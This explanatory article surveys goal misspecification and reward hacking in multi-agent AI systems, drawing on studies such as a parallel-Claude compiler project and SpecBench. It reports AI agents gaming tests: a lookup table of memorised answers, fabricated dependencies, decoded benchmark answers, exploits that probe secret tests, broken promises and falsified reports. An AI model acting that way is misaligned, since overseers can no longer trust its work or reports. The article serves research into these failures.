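# Goal misspecification in multi-agent AI: how groups of agents come to pursue objectives their designers did not intend

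## What was intended, what was specified, and what each agent pursues

Goal misspecification is a mismatch between the result people want from an AI system and the objective they specify for it. The objective may be a reward in training, a test the system has to pass, or an instruction in plain language. It usually captures the intended result incompletely, so a capable system can satisfy the objective without producing that result.

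Much of the literature on this problem concerns one system at a time, but developers increasingly run several together. An *agent* is an AI program, today usually a language model with tools, that repeatedly takes an action, such as editing a file, observes the result, and chooses its next action. A *multi-agent system* is several agents acting in a shared environment and affecting one another's results. Each agent works from its own instructions, so there are more objectives to get wrong, and the outcome also depends on how the agents' work fits together.

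Suppose a designer tells a team of coding agents to make a suite of tests pass. The designer wants working software. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes such a team. In early 2026 Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a lock file, did the work, merged it into the common code and started again. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the surrounding environment, because the check on the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem."

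To some extent it did. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, ran the finished compiler on their own tests. It passed 97.8% of 46 tests of single language features, but only 83.3% of a further 299. Nearly all of the roughly 50 failures came from a group of 61 tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. For example, it accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, and a command to leave a loop where there was no loop. They trace this to the test suite that guided the work, a standard collection of over 900 C programs, which checks that correct programs give correct output but not that incorrect ones give errors. They also describe the compiler as the product of continuous human supervision, but Carlini, who built it, describes agents working without active human intervention. It therefore seems safer to read this as a case where tests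 had largely replaced supervision.

### Notation

A few symbols make it easier to say where such a failure comes from.

- **U** is the *intended objective*: what the designer wants the system to bring about. People rarely write it down in full. For the compiler it would include refusing invalid programs.
- **R** is the *specified objective*: what the designer gives the group to pursue, or scores it on. For the compiler, roughly, it is the share of tests passed.
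- **R_i** is the specified objective of agent *i*. In Carlini's team it was often a single failing test that the agent had picked to work on.

*Misspecification* is a difference between the specified and intended objectives that can change which behaviour is best. Some differences are harmless. For example, a grader that scores every program ten points too high still ranks the programs correctly.

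Now write π for everything the team does, taken as a whole. Among the behaviours open to the team, let π_U be the one that scores best on U, and π_R the one that scores best on R. The gap is the loss in U that comes from optimising R instead:

gap = U(π_U) − U(π_R)

Zhao and colleagues had the coding agent Codex write a C compiler inside a search program that kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests, which the agent never sees. A later version contained no compiler. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table, and written a program that looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search kept it. Let R be the visible pass rate and U the held-out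 pass rate. If these two versions are the only options, the table scores higher on R, the compiler scores higher on U, and the gap in U is 43 percentage points. If the agent could also have written the benchmark's reference compiler, which passes everything, the gap is 100 points. The size of the gap therefore depends on what we assume the agents could have done.

Zhao and colleagues define their "reward hacking gap" differently, as the visible score minus the held-out score of a single program. For the table, this gap is 97 points. (*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the specified objective by means that fail the intended one.) Calculating the gap doesn't require knowing the best alternative. But a compiler that does nothing scores zero on both suites, so its gap is also zero. The held-out tests are also a finite suite, so they only approximate U.

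We also need to distinguish what the agents actually do. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to arrive in reasonable time without anything breaking. The *design specification* is the formula built into the robot, which might reward keeping away from other objects and penalize slowness. The *revealed specification* is how the robot behaves in use. In the notation above, the ideal specification is U and the design specification is R. The robot's behavior may match neither, because an agent trained on R may not end up pursuing R.

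### Where the specified objective comes from

In a textbook account R is one formula. In current systems it has several sources, and they can disagree.

Training rewards are the most familiar source. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes this process for coding agents. The team takes a change that programmers made to a public code repository, restores the code to its state before the change, and rewards the agent if its fix passes the tests that came with the original. Each task's tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code, which shows that they can tell the two apart but not that they match the instruction. Some instructions were only a few words long or pointed to private discussions that the agent could not read, and some tests required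 output that reproduced the original programmers' typing errors. For other work, the team used scoring rubrics, signals from users' reactions, and a separate agent that inspects the finished code. The team considers all of these to be proxies for what people want.

When the thing in training is a team, the reward may also cover how the team organises itself. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorts the rewards in this literature into eight families, from a single shared score for the outcome to payments for individual messages or tool calls. The fullest public example comes from Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. It trained an *orchestrator*, an agent that creates and directs other agents, on

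r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

where r_perf scores the result of the task, r_parallel rewards a real speed-up over doing the work in sequence, and r_finish rewards having every sub-agent complete its part. A cruder bonus for parallel work invites the orchestrator to create sub-agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot reports shrinking both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that only the result counts at the end. Zhang found that people had set such weights by hand in every mixed reward in the survey. That makes them one more part of R that nobody derived from U.

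Prompts are a second source of the goals agents pursue, and they require no training. Carlini's prompt told each agent what to build, to break the problem into small pieces, and to keep going until the result was perfect. An instruction can also conflict with a check. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) examines agents that set up existing software, which depends on other packages that may be missing. Some agents passed the setup checks by fabricating the missing package. Telling them not to do this reduced the fabrication but did not eliminate it, and the checks still rewarded agents that broke the rule.

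When agents delegate work, they write many of the objectives themselves. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits a user's question and writes an objective for each sub-agent. Early versions wrote short objectives, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent then researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. No person wrote those R_i, and ordinarily no person reads them before the sub-agents start work.

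Finally, *graders* are the programs, models or people that score finished work. Anthropic scored its research system with a language model, using a rubric that included whether claims matched their sources, whether the answer was complete and whether the sources were good. Human testers found that the early agents tended to choose web pages written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative material such as academic papers, a bias the automated evaluation had missed. A grader influences behaviour even when no one trains on its scores. Codex's lookup table came from a search that involved no training and used the visible tests only to decide which version to keep.

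### Three places where a gap can open

The classic cases involve one agent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking raises that face, but turning the block upside down also does and is easier, so the arm learned to flip it. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to be in line with the blue one, conditions that are obvious once stated.

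In a system with one agent, the system and the agent are given the same objective, but with several agents, objectives can diverge in three places.

**The group's objective is wrong.** The compiler's acceptance of invalid programs is an example. Sixteen perfectly coordinated agents, each doing exactly what the tests rewarded, would have produced the same fault, and so would one agent working alone. Adding agents does not correct the objective, and a larger group may find its flaw faster. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), a review by an experienced compiler engineer, describes several design choices in the code that also suggested work towards passing tests rather than towards general solutions.

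**A sound objective is divided badly.** Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. One task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories were labelled as false and drew more views. In each team, a manager agent split the job into tickets for coding agents. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents mostly added hard-coded safeguards against misinformation (30 of 50 runs), while teams mostly built a bare predictor of views with no explicit safeguards (37 of 50). Teams tended to lose considerations that nobody had written into a ticket. This isn't a pure case of a sound objective divided badly, because the brief itself asked for views. The single agents repaired a flawed objective using norms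 from their training, and the teams lost that repair when they divided the work. With the later Opus 4.5, the difference between teams and single agents nearly vanished on two of the three groups of tasks but stayed as large as before on the news task. The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent difference.

**Sound individual objectives interact badly.** When Carlini's agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they stopped making progress. Each sensibly aimed to fix the bug in front of it, but the kernel is one large task rather than hundreds of separate tests, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. They made progress again after Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files with an existing compiler and only a random remainder with the new one, so that different agents encountered different bugs.

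A failure that is harder to see arises when agents with different aims take turns on the same piece of work. For example, a compiler setting might give fast programs at high values and small ones at low values. One agent, told to keep programs small, moves the setting halfway towards 0 on each turn. Another, told to make them fast, moves it halfway towards 90. The setting ends up alternating between 30 and 60. If the designer would have preferred 10, the agents won't settle there, because the end state depends only on their two targets and how far each agent moves per turn. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) analyses exchanges of this kind and finds that agents with fixed, differing objectives settle on biased results that further turns don't correct. If one agent can instead adjust its objective each turn to help the other, the exchange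 speeds up progress.

The notation can separate some of this. Let π_A be what the agents actually do when each pursues its own R_i. Then the total loss splits in two:

U(π_U) − U(π_A) = [U(π_U) − U(π_R)] + [U(π_R) − U(π_A)]

The first bracket is the loss from a wrong group objective. The second is the loss from having the agents pursue their separate objectives instead of R, whether the fault lies in the division or in the interaction. The second bracket can be negative, because if R is bad enough, a team too disorganised to achieve it may do less damage. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) borrows a related term for the whole left-hand side from economics. The term is *agency loss*, which means how far the system's behaviour falls short of what someone delegating a task intended. The paper adds that a sub-agent holds private information, such as its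 reasoning and intermediate results, which whoever delegated the work can observe only with added effort or expense.

Division and interaction differ mainly in where to look for the fault. If the manager leaves a constraint out of a ticket, a careful reader of that ticket can notice the omission. When the fault is in how the agents interact, each instruction looks correct on its own, and the problem appears only when the agents run together.

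### Failures that look similar

A team can do badly on U because it lacks the ability, and this can be hard to distinguish from misspecification. The most common failure in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues was of this ambiguous kind, rather than a trick like the lookup table. On a database task, agents wrote separate code for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, which combined the query types. The agent may have stopped there because passing the visible tests was enough, or because it could not build anything better.

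One way to find out is to improve R. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the database task, the difference between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9, so most of it had come from the missing tests. On the C compiler the difference rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests that the agents found those combinations too hard. The difference can therefore reflect both missing tests and the agents' limited ability. Since weaker models show larger differences, some of what the benchmark reports as reward hacking is probably limited ability.

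Misuse differs from misspecification. When an attacker directs agents to break into a network and they do so, the specified objective expresses what the attacker wants. Rudner and Toner point out that a well-specified system can still cause harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. An attacker who slips new instructions to someone else's agent changes that agent's R_i, but the flaw is in the system's security rather than in how its designer specified the objective.

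Agents may also clash because their owners want different things. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which agents negotiate the delivery of medical aid after an earthquake. One acts for a charity that wants aid to go where need is greatest, two for governments that put their own citizens first, and one for a haulage company that wants to limit its costs. If the aid arrives late, every agent may still have done exactly what its owner intended. Misspecification is a departure from an intended objective, and these owners share no objective beyond the general wish that aid arrive.

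*Goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent pursues a wrong goal in new situations although the specified objective was correct in training, is the related concept hardest to separate from misspecification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two agents. In a simulated three-dimensional world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It gained reward for a correct visit and lost reward for an incorrect one. During training, an "expert" bot often accompanied the agent, visiting the spheres in the right order and sometimes dropping out partway. The agent learned to follow the expert and remember the route, although it received no reward for following as such.

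The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and scored far lower than it would have by moving at random. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake and start exploring. It also still steered competently around obstacles, so it had not lost its skill. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary failure of ability.

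The reward in this experiment was correct both before and after the swap. Training did not determine whether the agent would learn "visit the spheres in order" or "follow the partner", since both earn the same reward with an expert partner. Multi-agent systems seem especially exposed to this problem because each agent's environment includes other agents, which can change.

Where the line falls depends partly on the definition. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition, training only with reliable partners would be a misspecification. The narrower definition, in which R covers only what the agents pursue or what is used to score them, is useful in practice because it separates cases that call for a better reward from cases that call for more varied training.

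### What counts as intent

Designers often don't have a complete U in mind, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Krakovna and colleagues point out that many faulty assumptions are details that never occurred to the designer, and the Qwen Team observes that people often can't say what they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Even so, it would be odd to conclude that nobody intended the red block to stay the right way up just because nobody had thought about it.

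A workable rule is that U covers whatever the designer would endorse or reject if shown the behaviour and its consequences. For example, Carlini's compiler could not produce compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it called an existing compiler for that stage. The kernel started, but Carlini says that Claude "simply cheats here", since the aim was a compiler written from scratch.

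The rule has limits. Unexpected solutions are sometimes better than what the designer had in mind, like Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell such cases apart. Designers also judge results by their own purposes. Carlini wanted to find out what a team of agents could just barely achieve, and didn't list the compiler's acceptance of invalid programs among its limitations. Someone who relied on the compiler every day would probably mind this more.

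For this reason the better experiments tie U to a standard outside the designer's head. Zhao and colleagues use held-out tests that add no requirement beyond the written description of the task. Shen and colleagues use the model developer's published rules of conduct. Their automated grader agreed moderately with human ratings of 74 proposals (rank correlation 0.57). Such standards are incomplete, but the agents' behaviour can't change them after the fact. Another response is to have the system treat R as uncertain. In *inverse reward design*, which Rudner and Toner describe, a system takes its written objective as one piece of evidence about what people want, and becomes more cautious in situations its designers may not have foreseen.

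When several people design a system, they may not share a single intended objective. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's ratings of its answers, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. OpenAI wanted the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but told raters during training to put helpfulness first. One of the model's developers guessed that some raters had preferred harmful answers like this one and others had not. Shah and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the model misgeneralised or did what its training rewarded.

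In such cases U can stand only for what the people responsible agree on. Beyond that, a gap can be defined only relative to a particular party, who has to be named. Choosing that party is more contentious in markets, where the agents belong to competitors. In the earthquake aid example, there is a separate gap for the charity, for each government and for the haulier, and there is no neutral way to add them up.

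## How stronger optimisation widens the gap

The search that ended with Codex's lookup table first found a genuine compiler. The tests had the same flaw throughout, but it did little harm until the search reached a program that fully exploited it. *Optimisation* here means any process that tends to move towards behaviour with a higher R, such as training, longer reasoning, picking the best of many attempts, or putting more agents on a job. The simplest case to analyse is a single agent, or a team that acts as one, with one R and one U.

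### Hackable rewards

How accurate does R have to be before it is safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this question a precise form. Call a complete rule for choosing actions a *policy*, and write R(π) and U(π) for the average total score that policy π earns on each objective. R and U are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

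R(π) < R(π′) and U(π) > U(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises R but lowers U. If the set contains no such pair, R and U are *unhackable*, and no improvement in R can reduce U.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If R gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice that scores higher on R is worse for the owner. If R gives a point only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms. Roughly, it is safe to leave things out of R if all of them together matter no more than any single thing that stays in.

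Even the first R is safe only because the robot's choices are so limited. If the robot can also toss a coin each day, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails, it averages 0.5 on both R and U. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on R and 1 on U. The pair is therefore hackable, because R ranks the coin-tosser above the kitchen-cleaner and the owner prefers the kitchen-cleaner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost always. If R and U are unhackable on the set of all *stochastic* policies, which may choose their actions at random, then either they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. This is because random choice lets an agent mix behaviours in any proportion. If R and U disagree even about how much better one behaviour is than another, they will rank some pair of mixtures in opposite orders.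 The result still holds for only the policies that come close to maximising R, or only those that are nearly deterministic. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which each reward depends on the current state and action.

For a finite list of policies, the result is the opposite. As long as at least two policies on the list behave differently, every U has some unhackable R that is neither trivial nor equivalent to U. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the shortest possible list, proving that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to two policies: the one that maximises the repaired reward, and a reference policy. This means, roughly, that optimising the repaired reward won't leave the designer worse off than the reference policy would.

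The theorem has limited implications for practice. A pair counts as hackable however small the loss in U, and the theorem doesn't show whether any real training process would move from π to π′. It also covers behaviours that score badly on R and very well on U, which an optimiser is unlikely to come across. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they say their definition is arguably too strict. The theorem does rule out a guarantee based on R alone, so any assurance has to come from limits on what the agent can do or on how hard it optimises.

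In 2022, Pan and colleagues built faulty rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some experiments R and U rose together for a while, then U collapsed as R kept rising, so a designer who checked the results before the collapse would have found nothing wrong.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* how bad the result can get. In their model, the designer cares about L features of the world and wants more of each, but R includes only J of them, where J < L. A constraint limits what is possible, so the features compete for resources.

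Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values four features equally: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and community well-being. R includes only the first two, which are easier to measure. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has each feature at 5, for a total of 20. Optimising R pushes revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and the other two features to zero, for a total of 14.1. If the system starts with plenty of diversity and little revenue, U rises at first, because early gains in revenue require only small losses in diversity, and later falls.

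The loss in this example stops at 29%, because pushing a feature below zero would use up resources rather than free them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when it doesn't stop. Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles into a final state, every feature that R omits ends at its minimum. Their second gives the conditions under which optimisation must eventually drive U below any level one cares to name:

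- For every level u, the set of feasible states with U of at least u is *compact*, which here means that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted feature has a low enough minimum, so that it can keep falling long after the decline has begun to hurt.

When the first condition holds, this happens for every choice of J features and every optimisation method. Otherwise, it is not guaranteed.

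A case with two features, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose a + b cannot exceed 0, so beyond that point a gain in one has to come out of the other, and let

U = 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−b)

Each extra unit of a feature then adds less to U than the one before. R is equal to a. The world starts at a = −1 and b = 1, where U is about −1.1. As the agent raises a and lowers b by the same amount, U climbs to 0 when both features are 0, then falls back to −1.1 when a reaches 1 and to −18.1 when a reaches 3. R rises throughout. If U had been a + b, the same trade would have left U unchanged however far it went. With diminishing value, U falls because the agent keeps adding to a feature that is already plentiful by taking from one that is increasingly scarce.

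Whether a real task meets the second condition depends on what R leaves out. If R leaves out the rejection of invalid programs by a compiler, the loss is limited, because the compiler can do no worse than accept all of them. Money, or the security of other people's computers, can fall much further. The theorem describes the limit of unending optimisation and doesn't specify how much optimisation is too much.

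Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the agent from changing the features that R omits. Every gain in a suitable R is then a gain in U, but somebody has to stop the agent from changing many features, some of them unknown. The other is to keep revising R so that it always covers the features that currently matter most. This works if the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. If the agent may be wasteful, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The limit on change between revisions seems hard for teams of agents to meet, because many agents working in parallel can change a lot before anyone checks.

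### An agent that only partly follows its grader

In both of these models the agent pursues only R. A language model has usually learned something about what people want, so it may do decent work even where nobody checks. Wang and Huang (2026) allow for this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which adapts a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. In that model, workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

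The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities of its work, and the grader measures K of them. The designer gives quality *i* the weight w_i, and the grader gives each measured quality the weight r_i. The agent acts as if its own weights were

λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i for a measured quality

(1 − λ)·w_i for an unmeasured quality

The weight on the grader, λ, is a number between 0 and 1. It describes the agent's behaviour, not its inner workings. One would estimate it by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation.

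Suppose there are four qualities and the designer gives each a weight of 1. The grader measures two of them, also with weight 1. Effort e produces √e of a quality, and the agent has 4 units of effort to divide. U is highest, at 4, when each quality gets one unit. The agent maximises its own weighted total by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of its weights. At λ = 0.5 those weights are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the agent puts 1.6 units into each measured quality and 0.4 into each unmeasured one. U falls to 3.79, a loss of 5.1%. At λ = 0.9 each unmeasured quality gets 0.02 units and U falls to 3.10, a loss of 22.6%.

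At λ = 1 the loss would be 29.3%, the same as in the recommender example, because the two problems are identical. When returns grow with the square root of effort, a limit on the sum of the squares is a limit on total effort.

Wang and Huang prove the general version, which assumes diminishing returns, a finite budget, at least one quality that the grader doesn't measure, and λ strictly between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and U stays below its ideal value. Better training or a better grader can reduce this shortfall, but some remains as long as the conditions hold.

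Stronger optimisation can take two forms in this example. If the agent becomes more capable because it has a larger budget, the designer gets more of every quality, including the unmeasured ones, and the percentage loss doesn't change, but the loss grows if the agent gives more weight to the grader. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, extra optimisation can make things worse outright, because the agent can use up what already exists as well as neglect to produce more.

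Wang and Huang also suggest calculating a *distortion index* for each quality before deployment by dividing the agent's weight by the designer's. If all qualities matter equally to the designer and require the same effort, the index ranks them correctly by how much effort they will get. Its actual value is less reliable, because an agent can overinvest in a measured quality even when the index is below 1, where Wang and Huang state that it always underinvests. If the grader's weight in the λ = 0.5 example drops from 1 to 0.9, the index for the measured qualities is 0.95, but each still gets 1.57 units of effort against an ideal of 1. Calculating the index also requires the designer's weights, which people can rarely write down.

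### Do more tools mean more distortion?

Wang and Huang also claim that reward hacking becomes more severe, without bound, as agents get more tools. The first of the argument's two steps is sound. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of one suits the other. If all pairs interact, ten tools produce 55 qualities and a hundred produce 5,050. A designer who runs five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with ten tools but only 10% with a hundred. *Coverage*, the share of the qualities that the grader measures, therefore falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. The same arithmetic should apply to agents, since a team of 16 contains 120 pairs, although Wang and Huang leave teams to later work.

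The second step, from falling coverage to growing distortion, relies on the paper's first result. That result shows only that some loss exists whenever the grader misses something, not that the loss grows as the grader misses more. In the example, the table keeps two measured qualities and adds unmeasured ones, and the loss often doesn't grow.

| Weight on the grader (λ) | 4 qualities | 6 qualities | 22 qualities | 100 qualities |
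| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 22.6% | 31.4% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 29.3% | 42.3% | 69.8% | 85.9% |

At λ = 0.5, increasing the number of qualities from 4 to 100 cuts the loss from 5.1% to 0.9%. With 100 qualities, the two measured ones get nearly four times their ideal effort, but this is less than 8% of the budget. The other 98 each get about 94% of their ideal effort. At λ = 0.9, the loss rises to a peak at 22 qualities and then falls. The loss keeps rising towards 100% only at λ = 1, which the proof excludes.

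The claim does hold if the grader's total weight grows with the size of the task, so that two checks carry as much weight as all the qualities together. This seems realistic when a designer makes the whole value of a job depend on a few tests. At λ = 0.5 the loss then rises from 10.6% with four qualities to 72.5% with a hundred. So more tools can mean more distortion, depending on how heavily the agent weighs the few things the grader still measures. Wang and Huang propose testing this directly by giving one model toolsets of different sizes and measuring the qualities that nobody grades.

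They also argue that a single overall judgement could not cover everything, because one score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This seems wrong even within their model, where the agent already responds to a single weighted sum. A single score would cause no distortion if it weighed every quality as the designer does, but a grader that can do that is hard to build in practice.

### A conjectured threshold

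The discussion so far has assumed a fixed grader, but Wang and Huang also consider an agent that can spend effort making its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that the agent does best by putting effort into the work itself until its capability passes a threshold, after which further work adds so little to its score that degrading the evaluation raises the score more. Just past the threshold, a more capable agent could leave the designer worse off than a less capable one.

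They state that the conjecture is unproved. It assumes that evaluation coverage does not grow as agents become more capable, and a full proof would also have to show that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability. The assumption about coverage can fail if designers use the same models to improve their graders. The conjecture is best read as a reason to study whether more capable agents interfere with graders more often, not as a way to predict when they will start.

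### What reinforcement learning does

The models do not establish whether training makes agents weigh the grader more heavily. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which an AI model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, an agent has to complete a set of small tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The agent knows that a script will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Making up the missing answer counts as gaming the setting. In another, an agent that sorts a user's email can hide a message recommending a different assistant. To rule out an innocent explanation, the researchers subtract the rate at which the agent hides a similar message about an unrelated product.

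They then compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, including DeepSeek V3 and R1 as one pair. In all four pairs, the later model exploited the settings more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding and mathematics problems in this kind of training.

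Part of this rise probably reflects ability, since some of the earlier models made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have a chance to exploit them. More reasoning at the time of use has no clear effect. All six models tested exploited more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model exploited less often at high effort in at least one setting. Two Claude models exploited at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

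*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model changes its behaviour when it comes to believe that its grader rewards something else. The researchers used four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's model o3, taken before any safety training. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents say that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses more single quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Any of the snapshots could write either kind, so ability has little effect on the result.

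The researchers did this for three matters of coding style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law as a control. Covering both directions of each pairing took 36 trained copies of each snapshot. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, whichever authority opposed it. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that later snapshots just absorb the documents better, because that should have widened every gap.

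In one test of honesty, an agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing at all costs and a leadership that insists on honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership insists on finishing at all costs. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's rate before it saw any documents was close to 87%, so the documents about a ruthless grader hardly made it less honest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the agent can falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

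On two of the four main coding evaluations, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of four evaluations it failed to show that a model trained to please users preferred them to the grader. All four snapshots come from one training run without safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 released to the public. Still, this is the closest anyone has come to measuring something like Wang and Huang's λ during training, and the measured value rose. Models that had learned to cheat on tests showed a larger effect. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to reward hack.

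Training could have this effect because reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader checks, can earn extra reward on every kind of task. If training covers a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on only one earns extra reward in about 1% of training. In *Physics of RL*'s toy mathematical model of this reasoning, enough variety in training allows reward-seeking to dominate by the end, even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for testing such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the toy model is right, training on more kinds of task, a standard remedy for narrow tricks, may encourage the broader habit.

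This is a problem because training can fail to detect reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that pursues the designer's goal behave identically wherever the grader is right, so training has nothing to penalise there. In the terms used earlier, this reward-seeking would be goal misgeneralisation, and it becomes reward hacking wherever the grader is wrong.

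In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this case. A successful exploit then counts as following instructions, so it is less likely to teach a general habit of cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the technique has worked better than other measures. It has known gaps, though, and nobody understands well why it works.

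### Whether more capable models exploit more

The evidence Rogero gathered shows fairly consistently that more capable models find more sophisticated exploits. Early cases were simple, such as a simulated boat that went in circles collecting bonuses instead of racing. By March 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. Sixteen other attempts failed. In June, METR, an independent evaluator, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

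It is less clear whether more capable models exploit more *often*. Rogero, writing for an institute known for its warnings about advanced AI, calls the results mixed. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally exploit more often, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which sets tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, found the same pattern, except for Claude models. *SpecBench*, the benchmark that included the lookup table, found less reward hacking in more capable models, but its scores partly reflect ability, so this is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks.

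The developer seems to matter as well as capability. Among the models Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, Grok 4 exploited the most and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least, although all three were leading models of 2025. That ranking doesn't hold for every task or for later versions. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the grader in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. Cursor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up 63% of its correct solutions on another benchmark.

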